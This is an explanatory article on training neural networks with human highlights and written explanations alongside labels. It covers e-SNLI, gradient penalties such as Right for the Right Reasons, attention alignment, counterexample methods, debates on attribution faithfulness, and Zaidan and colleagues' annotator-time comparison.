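# Learning from highlights and written explanations instead of labels alone in deep learning

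## What does an explanation tell a model that a label does not?

People usually train a neural network by showing it many examples with the right answer for each. In methods that learn from explanations, they also give the reason for the answer, either by marking the part of the example that matters or by writing a sentence or two. Researchers have tried this since at least 2004, first with small text classifiers and more recently with large language models. They hope to train models that need fewer examples or perform better on unfamiliar data.

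A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Ordinary training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y for input x. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.99, it is 0.01. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the network puts all its probability on the correct label, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works out for cats and dogs. Gradient descent, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces as the basis of the popular training algorithms, repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that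 lowers the loss.

Many networks in recent studies start as pretrained models, which have already learned to predict words across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues their training on a smaller set of examples for one task.

In this procedure, a person contributes only the label y to each example. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less if one answer is more common than the other. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, call such labels "the minimum possible supervision" for learning a task. Training of this kind is called label-only supervision below.

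A million one-bit labels can teach a network a great deal, but they don't specify which of the rules that fit them the network should follow. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) use photographs of two bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which look the same apart from the size of the beak. With few photographs, a rule about beaks fits the labels, but a rule about branches or sky might too. Tao and Shokri report that running the same algorithm repeatedly on the same dataset can produce models with similar accuracy but drastically different decision rules. Drawing a small square around each beak eliminates many of the alternatives.

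A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without causing it, and so fails elsewhere. A well-known case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Gururangan and colleagues found that a model given only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, so the model can often guess the label without the premise.

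### One pair of sentences, explained three ways

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to the SNLI dataset. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022; NLP is natural language processing) uses one of its pairs as an example. The premise is "A 2-3 year old blond child is kneeling on a couch," the hypothesis is "The child has brown hair," and the label is contradiction.

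A highlight, which many papers call a rationale, is a subset of the input that a person marks as the reason for the label. Here the annotator marked "blond" and "brown". A free-text explanation gives a reason in ordinary language and can use words from outside the input, as in "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond." A semi-structured explanation is also text, but it names the parts of the input it refers to. For this pair, one might write: X is "blond", Y is "brown", X and Y describe the same child's hair, and they are different colours, so the label is contradiction.

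*Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a semi-structured explanation for the question of when Queen Victoria's funeral was held. It defines X as "funeral" and Y as "held", then lists conditions, such as that X is within three words to the left of Y in the passage and that "on" comes directly before the answer. A program can check each condition on a new question.

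The input x is a sequence of L elements, and the highlight a is a sequence of L scores, one per element. The scores can be any real numbers, but in practice they are often 0 or 1. The blond-child pair has 16 words, so a has 16 entries, with a₅ = a₁₅ = 1 and zeros everywhere else. The free-text explanation e is a word sequence of any length.

Camburu and colleagues collected both highlights and written explanations from crowdworkers, who saw each premise-hypothesis pair with its label, highlighted the essential words and then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The workers often used templates ("Just because ... doesn't mean ..."), so the team had about 11% of the explanations rewritten. The error rate was 9.62% in a hand-checked sample of 1,000, and about twice that for entailment,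 where the hypothesis often just repeats part of the premise.

Written explanations carry information that a model does not get from the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write the explanation from only the hypothesis, and about 7 of the first 100 explanations were correct. A network of the same design predicted 66 of the same 100 labels correctly.

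### What fits into a highlight, and what needs words

With 16 words there are 2¹⁶ possible highlights, so a highlight could in principle carry 16 bits, ten times what the label carries. The actual amount is lower, because annotators would never choose most of those highlights. The bits also indicate only which words matter. Highlighting "blond" and "brown" doesn't convey that hair has one colour at a time, so the model has to get that from somewhere else.

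Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, also distinguishes evidence from explanation. Highlights are evidence, and Tan holds that evidence alone does not explain a label because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the evidence is two sentences of the source text. The mechanism links them: "It" in the second sentence refers to the album in the first, and the date modifies "released". Tan separates both evidence and mechanism from procedures, which are rules that someone can apply without understanding them, such as calling two people married if "and his wife" appears between their names.

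Annotators can even highlight the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an e-SNLI pair where two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. An annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight types of reasoning, six that use only the text and two that draw on world knowledge. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one type. The most common type, at roughly three in ten, relied on social norms, customs or typical causes that the sentences do not state.

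The most direct test I know of how much the extra content in an explanation helps a model is in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). They built CoS-E, a set of human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The first version has 7,610 training and 950 validation questions with three options each, and the second has 9,741 and 1,221 with five. One annotator per question highlighted words in it and wrote a short reason. Rajani and colleagues gave these explanations to BERT, a pretrained model, during both training and testing. Accuracy was 63.8% with the question alone, 70.0% with the highlighted words added and 89.8% with the written reason.

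Rajani and colleagues conclude that written explanations supply much more than a pointer to the useful words. I think the figures support a weaker claim. The annotators knew the answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it, so the model can read off the label instead of learning the task, a problem called label leakage. When they kept only explanations that shared no word with any answer option, accuracy was 67.6%, slightly below the result with highlights. Only 23% of explanations passed that filter, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jump to 90% looks like leakage.

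Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, propose a measure that addresses part of this problem. They compare each explanation with a vacuous sentence b that only combines the input and the label, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, g′, predicts the label y from b. A second, g, predicts it from both b and the explanation e. The score is log g(y | e, b) − log g′(y | b). It is positive if the explanation adds support for the label, zero if it adds nothing and negative if it fails to support the label. Older measures scored vacuous sentences highly because they tested only whether an explanation helps a model predict the label.

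People also write vacuous explanations. Tan cites an e-SNLI annotator who justified the hypothesis that men are attending a festival by writing "The men are attending the festival." Even a diligent annotator who labels correctly may have no good reason to offer, just as most of us can predict that a car will start when we turn the key but few of us could explain why.

Highlights can also omit good evidence, a less obvious defect described in *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations. A highlight is sufficient if the marked words alone support the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it, the first phrase is sufficient, but a comprehensive highlight needs both. Annotators are typically asked for short, sufficient highlights, so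 they often leave a word unmarked (a zero in *a*) only because they have already marked enough. A method that penalises a model for using unmarked words will therefore sometimes penalise it for using good evidence.

### Target, input or prior

Once someone has collected explanations, there is still the question of where to put them. Hase and Bansal answer it from the standard formula for fitting a model with parameters θ to inputs X and labels Y:

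p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

The left side is how plausible the parameters are after training. On the right are three places where an explanation can go.

An explanation can be a target alongside Y. The network then has to output "contradiction" for the blond-child pair and also write the sentence about hair, and the loss counts errors in both.

An explanation can join X as an input, but it may leak the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the e-SNLI explanations without the sentence pairs, and it recovered the label 96.83% of the time. Asking a person to explain each new pair therefore amounts to asking for the label. Hase and Bansal instead retrieve explanations of other, similar examples, so that the sentence about blond and brown hair might help with a new pair about black and red hair. Similarly, people who write prompts for language models sometimes include a few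 solved examples with reasons, which doesn't change any weights. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons written by people and by models in that setting, using e-SNLI as one of its test sets.

Finally, an explanation can shape the prior, p(θ), which expresses our preferences among models before we see any labels. For example, training can penalise models that rely on "couch" rather than "blond". *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows in theory that such a constraint shrinks the set of candidate models, so fewer examples are needed to choose among them. But a constraint that is too strict can exclude every good model.

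These roles overlap more than they seem to. Hase and Bansal imagine a student who fits a line y = θx to noisy points, starting from a bell-shaped prior over the slope. A teacher who wants a steeper line can add a target, in the form of a point with a high enough y, or move the centre of the prior. The student ends up with the same slope either way. Hase and Bansal say that this is an illustration and that nobody has proved the same for neural language models.

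Hartmann and Sonntag sort the methods in actual use into four main groups. The last column adds Hase and Bansal's roles.

| Method | What happens to the explanation | Usual kind | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regularisation | An extra loss term compares the model's own importance scores with the human ones | Highlight | Prior |
| Semantic parsing | A parser turns the text into small rules that label new examples | Free text | Prior |
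| Multi-task learning | The model learns to predict the label and the explanation together | Either | Target |
| Explain, then predict | One model produces an explanation and another predicts the label from it | Either | Input |

They found almost no studies that compare these methods, or the kinds of explanation, with each other.

### What counts as an improvement

Studies also differ in what they try to improve. Data efficiency can mean using fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, or using less of the annotators' time, and a method can reduce one without reducing the other. In a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues, highlighting roughly doubled the time per document. At that rate, highlights save time only if they cut the number of documents needed by more than half. Hartmann and Sonntag suspect that writing explanations takes even longer, but could find no measurements.

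Other studies measure out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from a different source or situation than the training data, or how much the model relies on shortcuts. An ordinary test set can fail to show improvement in either. For example, SNLI's test hypotheses contain the same telltale words as its training hypotheses, so a model that stops using those words may well score lower.

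With language models, the "label" is often a verdict on a whole text. In reinforcement learning, the verdict takes the form of a reward, a number that scores an output, and training changes the weights of the model (called the policy) so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a right-or-wrong reward or a preference again provides only a single bit of information, even when the output runs to pages. Written criticism can locate the error or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than writing a full correct answer.

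How much an explanation adds also depends on what the model has already learned. Hase and Bansal note that large pretrained models store a lot of knowledge in their weights and can often infer the task from the input, so there may be nothing left for a person to explain. A small network trained from scratch on SNLI has to learn from examples that blond hair is not brown. A current language model has almost certainly learned this already, so the sentence about the blond child may teach it no more than the label "contradiction" does.

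## How are highlights built into a network's training?

The usual way to train on highlights is to add an explanation loss to the ordinary loss on the labels. The explanation loss compares the human highlight with attribution scores, which are numbers that estimate how much each part of the input influenced the network's prediction. In symbols:

L_total = L_label + α · L_exp, with L_exp = Σᵢ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ)

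Here aᵢ is the human score for part i of the input, âᵢ is the network's attribution score for the same part, and α sets the weight of the explanation loss. Hartmann and Sonntag give this form for text without specifying which distance to use. Some methods penalise only one kind of mismatch. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) deals with medical images that can show several conditions at once. It gives each annotated condition its own attribution map and penalises only the evidence outside the regions marked for that condition.

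Gradient descent can reduce the explanation loss only if small changes in the network's weights produce small, computable changes in the attribution scores. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says researchers usually choose differentiable scores for this reason. These scores come mainly from input gradients, attention weights, and maps or perturbation scores that estimate a region's contribution.

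### A worked example with two features

A network with two weights can show what the extra term does. Each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and each feature is +1 or −1. The correct label is the sign of x₁, and a person has highlighted x₁. In the training data x₂ always equals x₁, so x₂ is a shortcut that also predicts every label correctly. The network computes a score, or logit, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and gives the positive label probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

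Since the features always agree in training, z is w₁ + w₂ for every positive example and −(w₁ + w₂) for every negative one. The labels therefore constrain only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 4, the right answer gets a probability of 0.98, and weights of (4, 0) and (0, 4) fit the training data equally well. On new data where the features disagree, the first pair still gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, but the second gives it 0.02.

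Most training also includes weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights. When w₁ + w₂ = 4, the penalty 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 2. If the features then disagree, their contributions cancel, so z is 0 and the network does no better than chance.

Adding an explanation loss penalises the squared gradient of z with respect to x₂, which measures how fast z changes as x₂ changes. This gradient is w₂, so giving the loss a weight of 0.9 brings the total penalty to 0.1w₁² + 1.0w₂². Substituting w₁ = 4 − w₂ and setting the derivative to zero gives 2.2w₂ = 0.8, so w₂ is about 0.36 and w₁ about 3.64. When the features disagree, z is now 3.27 in the right direction, and the right answer gets a probability of about 0.96.

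The model's predictions on the training data are unchanged because the weights still sum to 4, so an ordinary test set would show no benefit. The shortcut also keeps some weight, since with a penalty of strength λ, w₂ is 0.4/(0.2 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

### Penalising input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied this idea to neural networks with two hidden layers. Their full loss, for N examples with D input dimensions and K classes, is

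L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The last term is weight decay. In the middle term, Aₙ_d is 1 if a person marked dimension d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise, so A is the reverse of a highlight. The derivative measures how fast the log-probabilities change with that input value. If an example has no annotation, its row of A is all zeros and it contributes only to the cross-entropy.

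Ross and colleagues decided against pushing the gradients up on the relevant parts, because a network's gradients should often be small even for relevant inputs when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked parts, since human annotations can be imprecise.

They tested the loss on an altered version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On the original images, their network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. They then put a 4 × 4 grey swatch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch's brightness depended on the digit y. It was 255 − 25y, so every 3 had a swatch of brightness 180. In the test images, the brightness was random. With ordinary training, the network now reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on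 the test set. When the researchers marked the swatches as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on the original images.

This is strong evidence that the penalty can remove a shortcut, but the case was easy because the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mark and marked them in every image. A second experiment, on small artificial images, needed only some of the images marked. Two rules fitted the labels equally well, one about the four corner pixels and one about the top row, and the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or only 50 if some of them appeared in every batch of training examples.

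λ₁ is hard to choose because it would normally be set to whichever value gives the best accuracy on held-out data, and held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label term and the explanation term are of similar size. If λ₁ is much higher, the label term has little effect and the network does no better than guessing.

The method also has a version for when nobody has annotated the data. It trains a network, treats the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with those inputs penalised, and repeats. An expert can then choose among the resulting networks. On the doctored digits, the second network already matched the accuracy on the original data, but in some later rounds the networks began to use the swatches again.

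### Attention weights, activation maps and perturbations

Many text networks turn each word into a vector and then take a weighted average of the vectors. The weights, which are positive and sum to 1, are attention weights. They look like ready-made attribution scores, and an explanation loss can push them towards the highlighted words. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a method for detecting hate speech, uses

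L_att = −Σᵢ Rᵢ log aᵢ

where Rᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and aᵢ is the attention on it. Take the 16-word pair about the blond child, with "blond" and "brown" highlighted. If the attention is spread evenly, each word gets 1/16 and the loss is 2 log 16, or about 5.5. The loss is lowest, at about 1.4, when the two highlighted words get half the attention each. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the squared difference between attention and highlight instead, and applies it only to offensive or hateful posts for which annotators marked some words.

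A transformer, the design behind BERT and today's language models, has many sets of attention weights. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head produces a table of weights from each position to every other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares two ways to get one score per word from a chosen head. One uses the attention from a special position at the start of the text, where classifiers read off the label. The other averages the attention from all positions. A loss on one head still lets the other 143 attend to any word.

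Grad-CAM, a class-activation map, is a common choice for images. It takes the feature maps in a late layer, weights each by how strongly it raises a class's score, and adds them into a coarse heat map. The target for such a map doesn't have to come from a person. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work by Talies and colleagues on images of cracks, where the target comes from the physical stress field around the crack's tip.

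Perturbation methods change parts of the input and record how the output changes. LIME, one of the best known, switches off many random combinations of words or image patches and fits a simple linear model to the results. This is too slow to do for every example at every training step. On the doctored digits, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. CDEP, a method by Rieger and colleagues, avoids the sampling by estimating the marked region's contribution directly, and penalises that contribution.

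All these losses assume that unmarked parts are irrelevant, which may be false when the highlights mark only enough evidence to support the label. They also assume that changing the attribution scores changes which parts of the input the network uses.

### Predicting the highlight, or selecting it first

Another approach trains the network to predict the highlights and does not constrain its attributions. One part of the network predicts the label, and another, which shares most of the same weights, predicts whether a person would highlight each word. This is meant to make the shared layers represent the important words more clearly and so improve label prediction.

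However, nothing forces it to. In the two-feature example, a second output could learn to always answer that x₁ is highlighted, while w₁ and w₂ stayed at 2 and 2. In one of the few direct comparisons, which Hartmann and Sonntag cite, Pruthi and colleagues found that this approach needed more training examples than an explanation loss and did slightly worse.

Select-then-predict models enforce the connection. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, build one from two copies of BERT. The first, the extractor g, reads the whole text x and outputs a mask α̂ with a value near 0 or 1 for each word. The second, the predictor f, receives only the masked text and outputs the label:

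g(x) → α̂, then f(m(x, α̂)) → ŷ

The masking function m replaces the vector eᵢ of each word with α̂ᵢeᵢ + (1 − α̂ᵢ)e_mask, where e_mask is a neutral vector BERT already uses for hidden words. The training loss is the label loss plus a second term. This term is the average error in predicting each word's human mark when training uses human highlights, and a penalty on the number of selected words when it doesn't.

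A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged. Lei and colleagues, who introduced this design in 2016, sampled masks at random and used reinforcement learning to estimate the gradient. Carton and colleagues use the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the extractor's scores and then converts them to values between 0 and 1. These values approximate a random choice, and ordinary gradient descent can still train the extractor through them.

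If every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, the predictor cannot use an unselected word directly. But the extractor processes the whole text, so the pattern of selected words can carry information about the rest. Human highlights can also carry such information. In e-SNLI, the annotation rules differed by label, and Carton and colleagues suspect that this is why a model trained partly on highlighted words alone could recover the label from them almost perfectly.

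Select-then-predict also needs highlights that are sufficient, because the predictor gets nothing else. Carton and colleagues tested this on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions where annotators marked the two to four sentences needed for each answer. A BERT model trained on full texts was 68% accurate, and its accuracy rose to 74% when it received only the human highlights at test time. Good selection can therefore help, but the model still got 26% of examples wrong with the highlights alone, and it answered 27% of those correctly when given the full texts.

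Carton and colleagues then deliberately damaged the highlights. The highlights lost their advantage over the full text once the researchers had dropped about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. An ordinary loss counts missed words and irrelevant words equally, so they gave missed words more weight. They also tried training only on highlights from which a model could predict the correct label. Changes like these improved accuracy over a plain BERT model by 3% on MultiRC and by 0.4% on e-SNLI.

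### Adding counterexamples

Another method turns highlights into more labelled data. If a person says that part of an example is irrelevant, changing that part shouldn't change the label, so one can add altered copies of the example with the same label and train as usual. For the sentence pair about the blond child, a copy might have the child kneeling on a rug instead of a couch, and the label would still be contradiction.

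*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its labels during training. The method, CAIPI, works in rounds. The program picks an unlabelled example that is likely to be informative, often one where the model is unsure, and shows the person the example, the predicted label and a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the person marks those parts. For each marked part, the program makes c copies of the example with that part randomised or replaced. It then adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

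The two-feature example shows why this works. Suppose we add to the positive example (1, 1) a copy, (1, −1), also labelled positive. With weights of (2, 2), the network gives the copy's label a probability of only 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With weights of (3.64, 0.36), the loss is 0.04. Training on the labels now favours the highlighted feature without a gradient penalty. Teso and Kersting give a similar argument for linear classifiers that maximise the margin between classes. If two copies that differ only in the irrelevant feature both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score, so that feature must have zero weight.

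They tried the copies on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing, with the same kind of corner swatches that Ross and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy per training image. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and using more copies per image exceeded that. No person took part in this experiment, and the corrections were always complete and correct.

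The effect of counterexamples also depended on the type of model. On the artificial images with two possible rules, they had little effect on a linear classifier that penalises squared weights, which tends to spread weight over many features. They clearly steered a linear classifier that penalises absolute weights, which tends to keep only a few features.

Counterexamples can change the model without using attributions, since an altered copy with a label tests the model's behaviour directly. CAIPI still needs attributions to find the problem, because a person can't correct a shortcut that the LIME explanation doesn't show. Someone also has to know how to change the irrelevant part without disturbing the rest. This is easy when randomising a grey swatch, but randomising the background of a medical scan, or half the words in a sentence, may produce inputs unlike any the model will receive in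 use.

### Do attributions show what a network uses?

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes testing faithfulness by removing the components that an explanation identifies as important and checking whether performance falls accordingly. An explanation loss makes attributions more plausible almost by definition, but it helps the model only if the attributions are also faithful and stay so during training.

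In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the idea that attention weights faithfully show which words a network relies on. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on classification, question answering and inference. They then compared how attention and input gradients ranked the words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 on film reviews and was around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

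They also kept the trained networks fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. For one negative review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

The likely cause is that a recurrent network mixes information between positions. The vector at "was" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The exceptions among recurrent networks included one that identified diabetes in hospital notes. Its predictions depended on a few telltale words, and shuffling the attention changed them a lot.

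Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights separately for each text, although the rest of the network had learned to work with the original ones. This doesn't show that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be a good one. Some of the datasets were also poor tests, because giving every word equal attention barely lowered performance.

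Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to copy the original outputs while making the attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. This worked on film reviews. The difference in attention reached 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69, and the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. But the new weights were worse at identifying the important words. A simple model that processes each word separately scored 0.700 with these weights fixed in place, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The same test on medical notes about anaemia showed no difference.

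This is a good defence of reading attention in a normally trained network, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to train on highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is itself a network with an extra loss on its attention, and that loss changed the attention a lot but hardly affected the predictions. A loss that pulls attention towards human highlights could do the same. The comparison isn't exact, because they explicitly trained the adversary to keep its predictions the same, whereas an explanation loss allows them to change.

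How closely attention and predictions are connected also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversarial networks for question answering and inference that would make the same predictions with different attention. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), attention was generally harder to change without changing the output in networks that also learned to predict hidden words.

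More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly in four language models by adding a bias that raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. The bias had no effect on the behaviour of two models and no clear benefit in the other two. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and people would rarely highlight these kinds of words and punctuation. The researchers also didn't retrain the models, so the result is little evidence of what an attention loss would do over many training steps.

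The case that input gradients are faithful is stronger, because they are derivatives of the model's own output and so correctly describe its response to very small changes in the input. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that, for differentiable classifiers, input gradients give the strongest possible guarantees that positively scored features raise the output and negatively scored ones lower it.

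Gradient-based highlights can still be manipulated. An experiment in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) adds a loss that pushes a network's input gradients onto an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. Classification accuracy stayed the same, and Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable too. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) does something similar for text by combining a normal model with a second one that has large gradients on words such as "How" but doesn't affect the predicted label.

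*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) explains how a classifier's logit gradients can change while its predictions stay the same. A classifier computes a logit for each class and converts the logits to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. A network could therefore satisfy a penalty on the gradient of one class's logit without changing any prediction. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradients of log-probabilities, which adding g(x) doesn't affect.

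Their penalty has a different weakness, which is that it controls the gradient only at the training examples. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem. If the score in the two-feature example is z = 2(3x₂ − x₂³) instead of linear, the network ignores x₁ completely. The score is 4 at x₂ = 1 and −4 at x₂ = −1, and its slope is zero at both points. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, although the network uses only the shortcut. When the features disagree, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.02.

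Unlike a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, a flexible network can have a zero gradient for an input feature at every training point and still depend on that feature elsewhere. Heo and colleagues prove, for a simple regression problem, that zero gradients at the training points remove the dependence elsewhere only if the fitted function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

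Their alternative is a more demanding form of counterexample. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the change to the irrelevant parts that raises the label loss most, and training then reduces the loss on that altered input:

L = Σₙ [ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ)]

The mask mₙ is 1 for irrelevant parts, so the change ε affects only those parts, and κ limits the size of ε. In the cubic example, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 raises the loss from 0.02 to 4, which shows that the model relies on the shortcut.

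This search gets harder when there are many irrelevant inputs. Heo and colleagues made another version of the digit images, in which a decoy that gave away the label filled half of each picture. On test images with misleading decoys, ordinary training reached 15% accuracy, the gradient penalty 73%, the search for harmful changes 68%, and the penalty and search together 97%. The gradient penalty alone made the network insensitive to both the decoy and the digit. A related method that trains against a whole range of changes at once kept the network sensitive to the digit but didn't fully remove the decoy's influence.

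## How many labels do highlights save, and at what cost in annotator time?

Highlighting the reasons for a label takes time that an annotator could spend labelling more examples, so highlights save work only if they improve a model more than those extra labels would. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier on highlights and timed the people who made them, so their figures allow a direct comparison.

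The study used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and kept 200 for testing. In the other 1,800, one of the researchers highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it, an average of 8.55 per review.

The classifier was a support vector machine, here a linear model with one weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. A review's score is w · x, where x records which words occur in it, and a score above zero means a positive review. Training looks for small weights that give each review i, with label yᵢ of +1 or −1, a score on the correct side of zero with some room to spare:

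yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1

A review can break this rule at a cost. For each highlight j, Zaidan and colleagues also made a contrast example vᵢⱼ, which is the same review without the highlighted phrase, and added a second rule:

yᵢ (w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ

The classifier now has to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a margin μ, but it doesn't have to classify the copy correctly.

Suppose the highlight in a positive review is "the romance was enchanting". Since x records only whether a word occurs, and "the" and "was" almost certainly occur elsewhere in the review, deleting the phrase changes only the entries for "romance" and "enchanting". So the second rule requires the weights of these two words to add up to a certain positive amount, whereas the label alone constrains only the sum of hundreds of words' weights.

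With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, cutting errors by about a third. The text outside the highlights also mattered, since training on the highlighted phrases alone lowered accuracy even more than removing those phrases from the reviews did.

### What the extra time buys

Two of the researchers and two paid students took part in the timing study. Each labelled 50 reviews, labelled and highlighted another 50, and highlighted a further 50 whose labels they already knew. Doing both jobs took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as labelling alone, which Zaidan and colleagues describe as roughly double for everyone except the last. They argue that a reader has to find some evidence to choose a label anyway, so the only extra work is marking it. The student with the ratio of 4.5 was also the fastest at labelling, taking about 28 seconds a review compared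 with 62 for the other student, so the same time spent marking phrases would raise that student's ratio the most.

The table below combines these times with the accuracy results. One unit is the time needed to label one review, and a highlighted review takes two units.

| Training reviews | Of these, highlighted | Time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
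| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

In 1,600 units of annotator time, highlighting 800 reviews gives 89.3% accuracy and labelling 1,600 gives 88.5%. The difference is less than two of the 200 test reviews, so the two approaches are roughly equal. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews is more efficient, because it reaches nearly the same accuracy in three-quarters of the time. Even if a highlighted review took three times as long as a plain one, this would take no longer than 1,600 plain labels, since 400 + 3 × 400 = 1,600. Three of the four annotators took less than three times as long. At the fourth annotator's ratio, the same work would take 2,200 units.

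Highlights look better once there are already many labels. Going from 800 to 1,600 plain labels added 1.6 percentage points. If doubling again added as much, 3,200 plain labels would reach about 90%, while 1,600 highlighted reviews, which take the same time to annotate, reach 92.2%. The 90% figure is an extrapolation, but the gains from adding plain labels were already shrinking.

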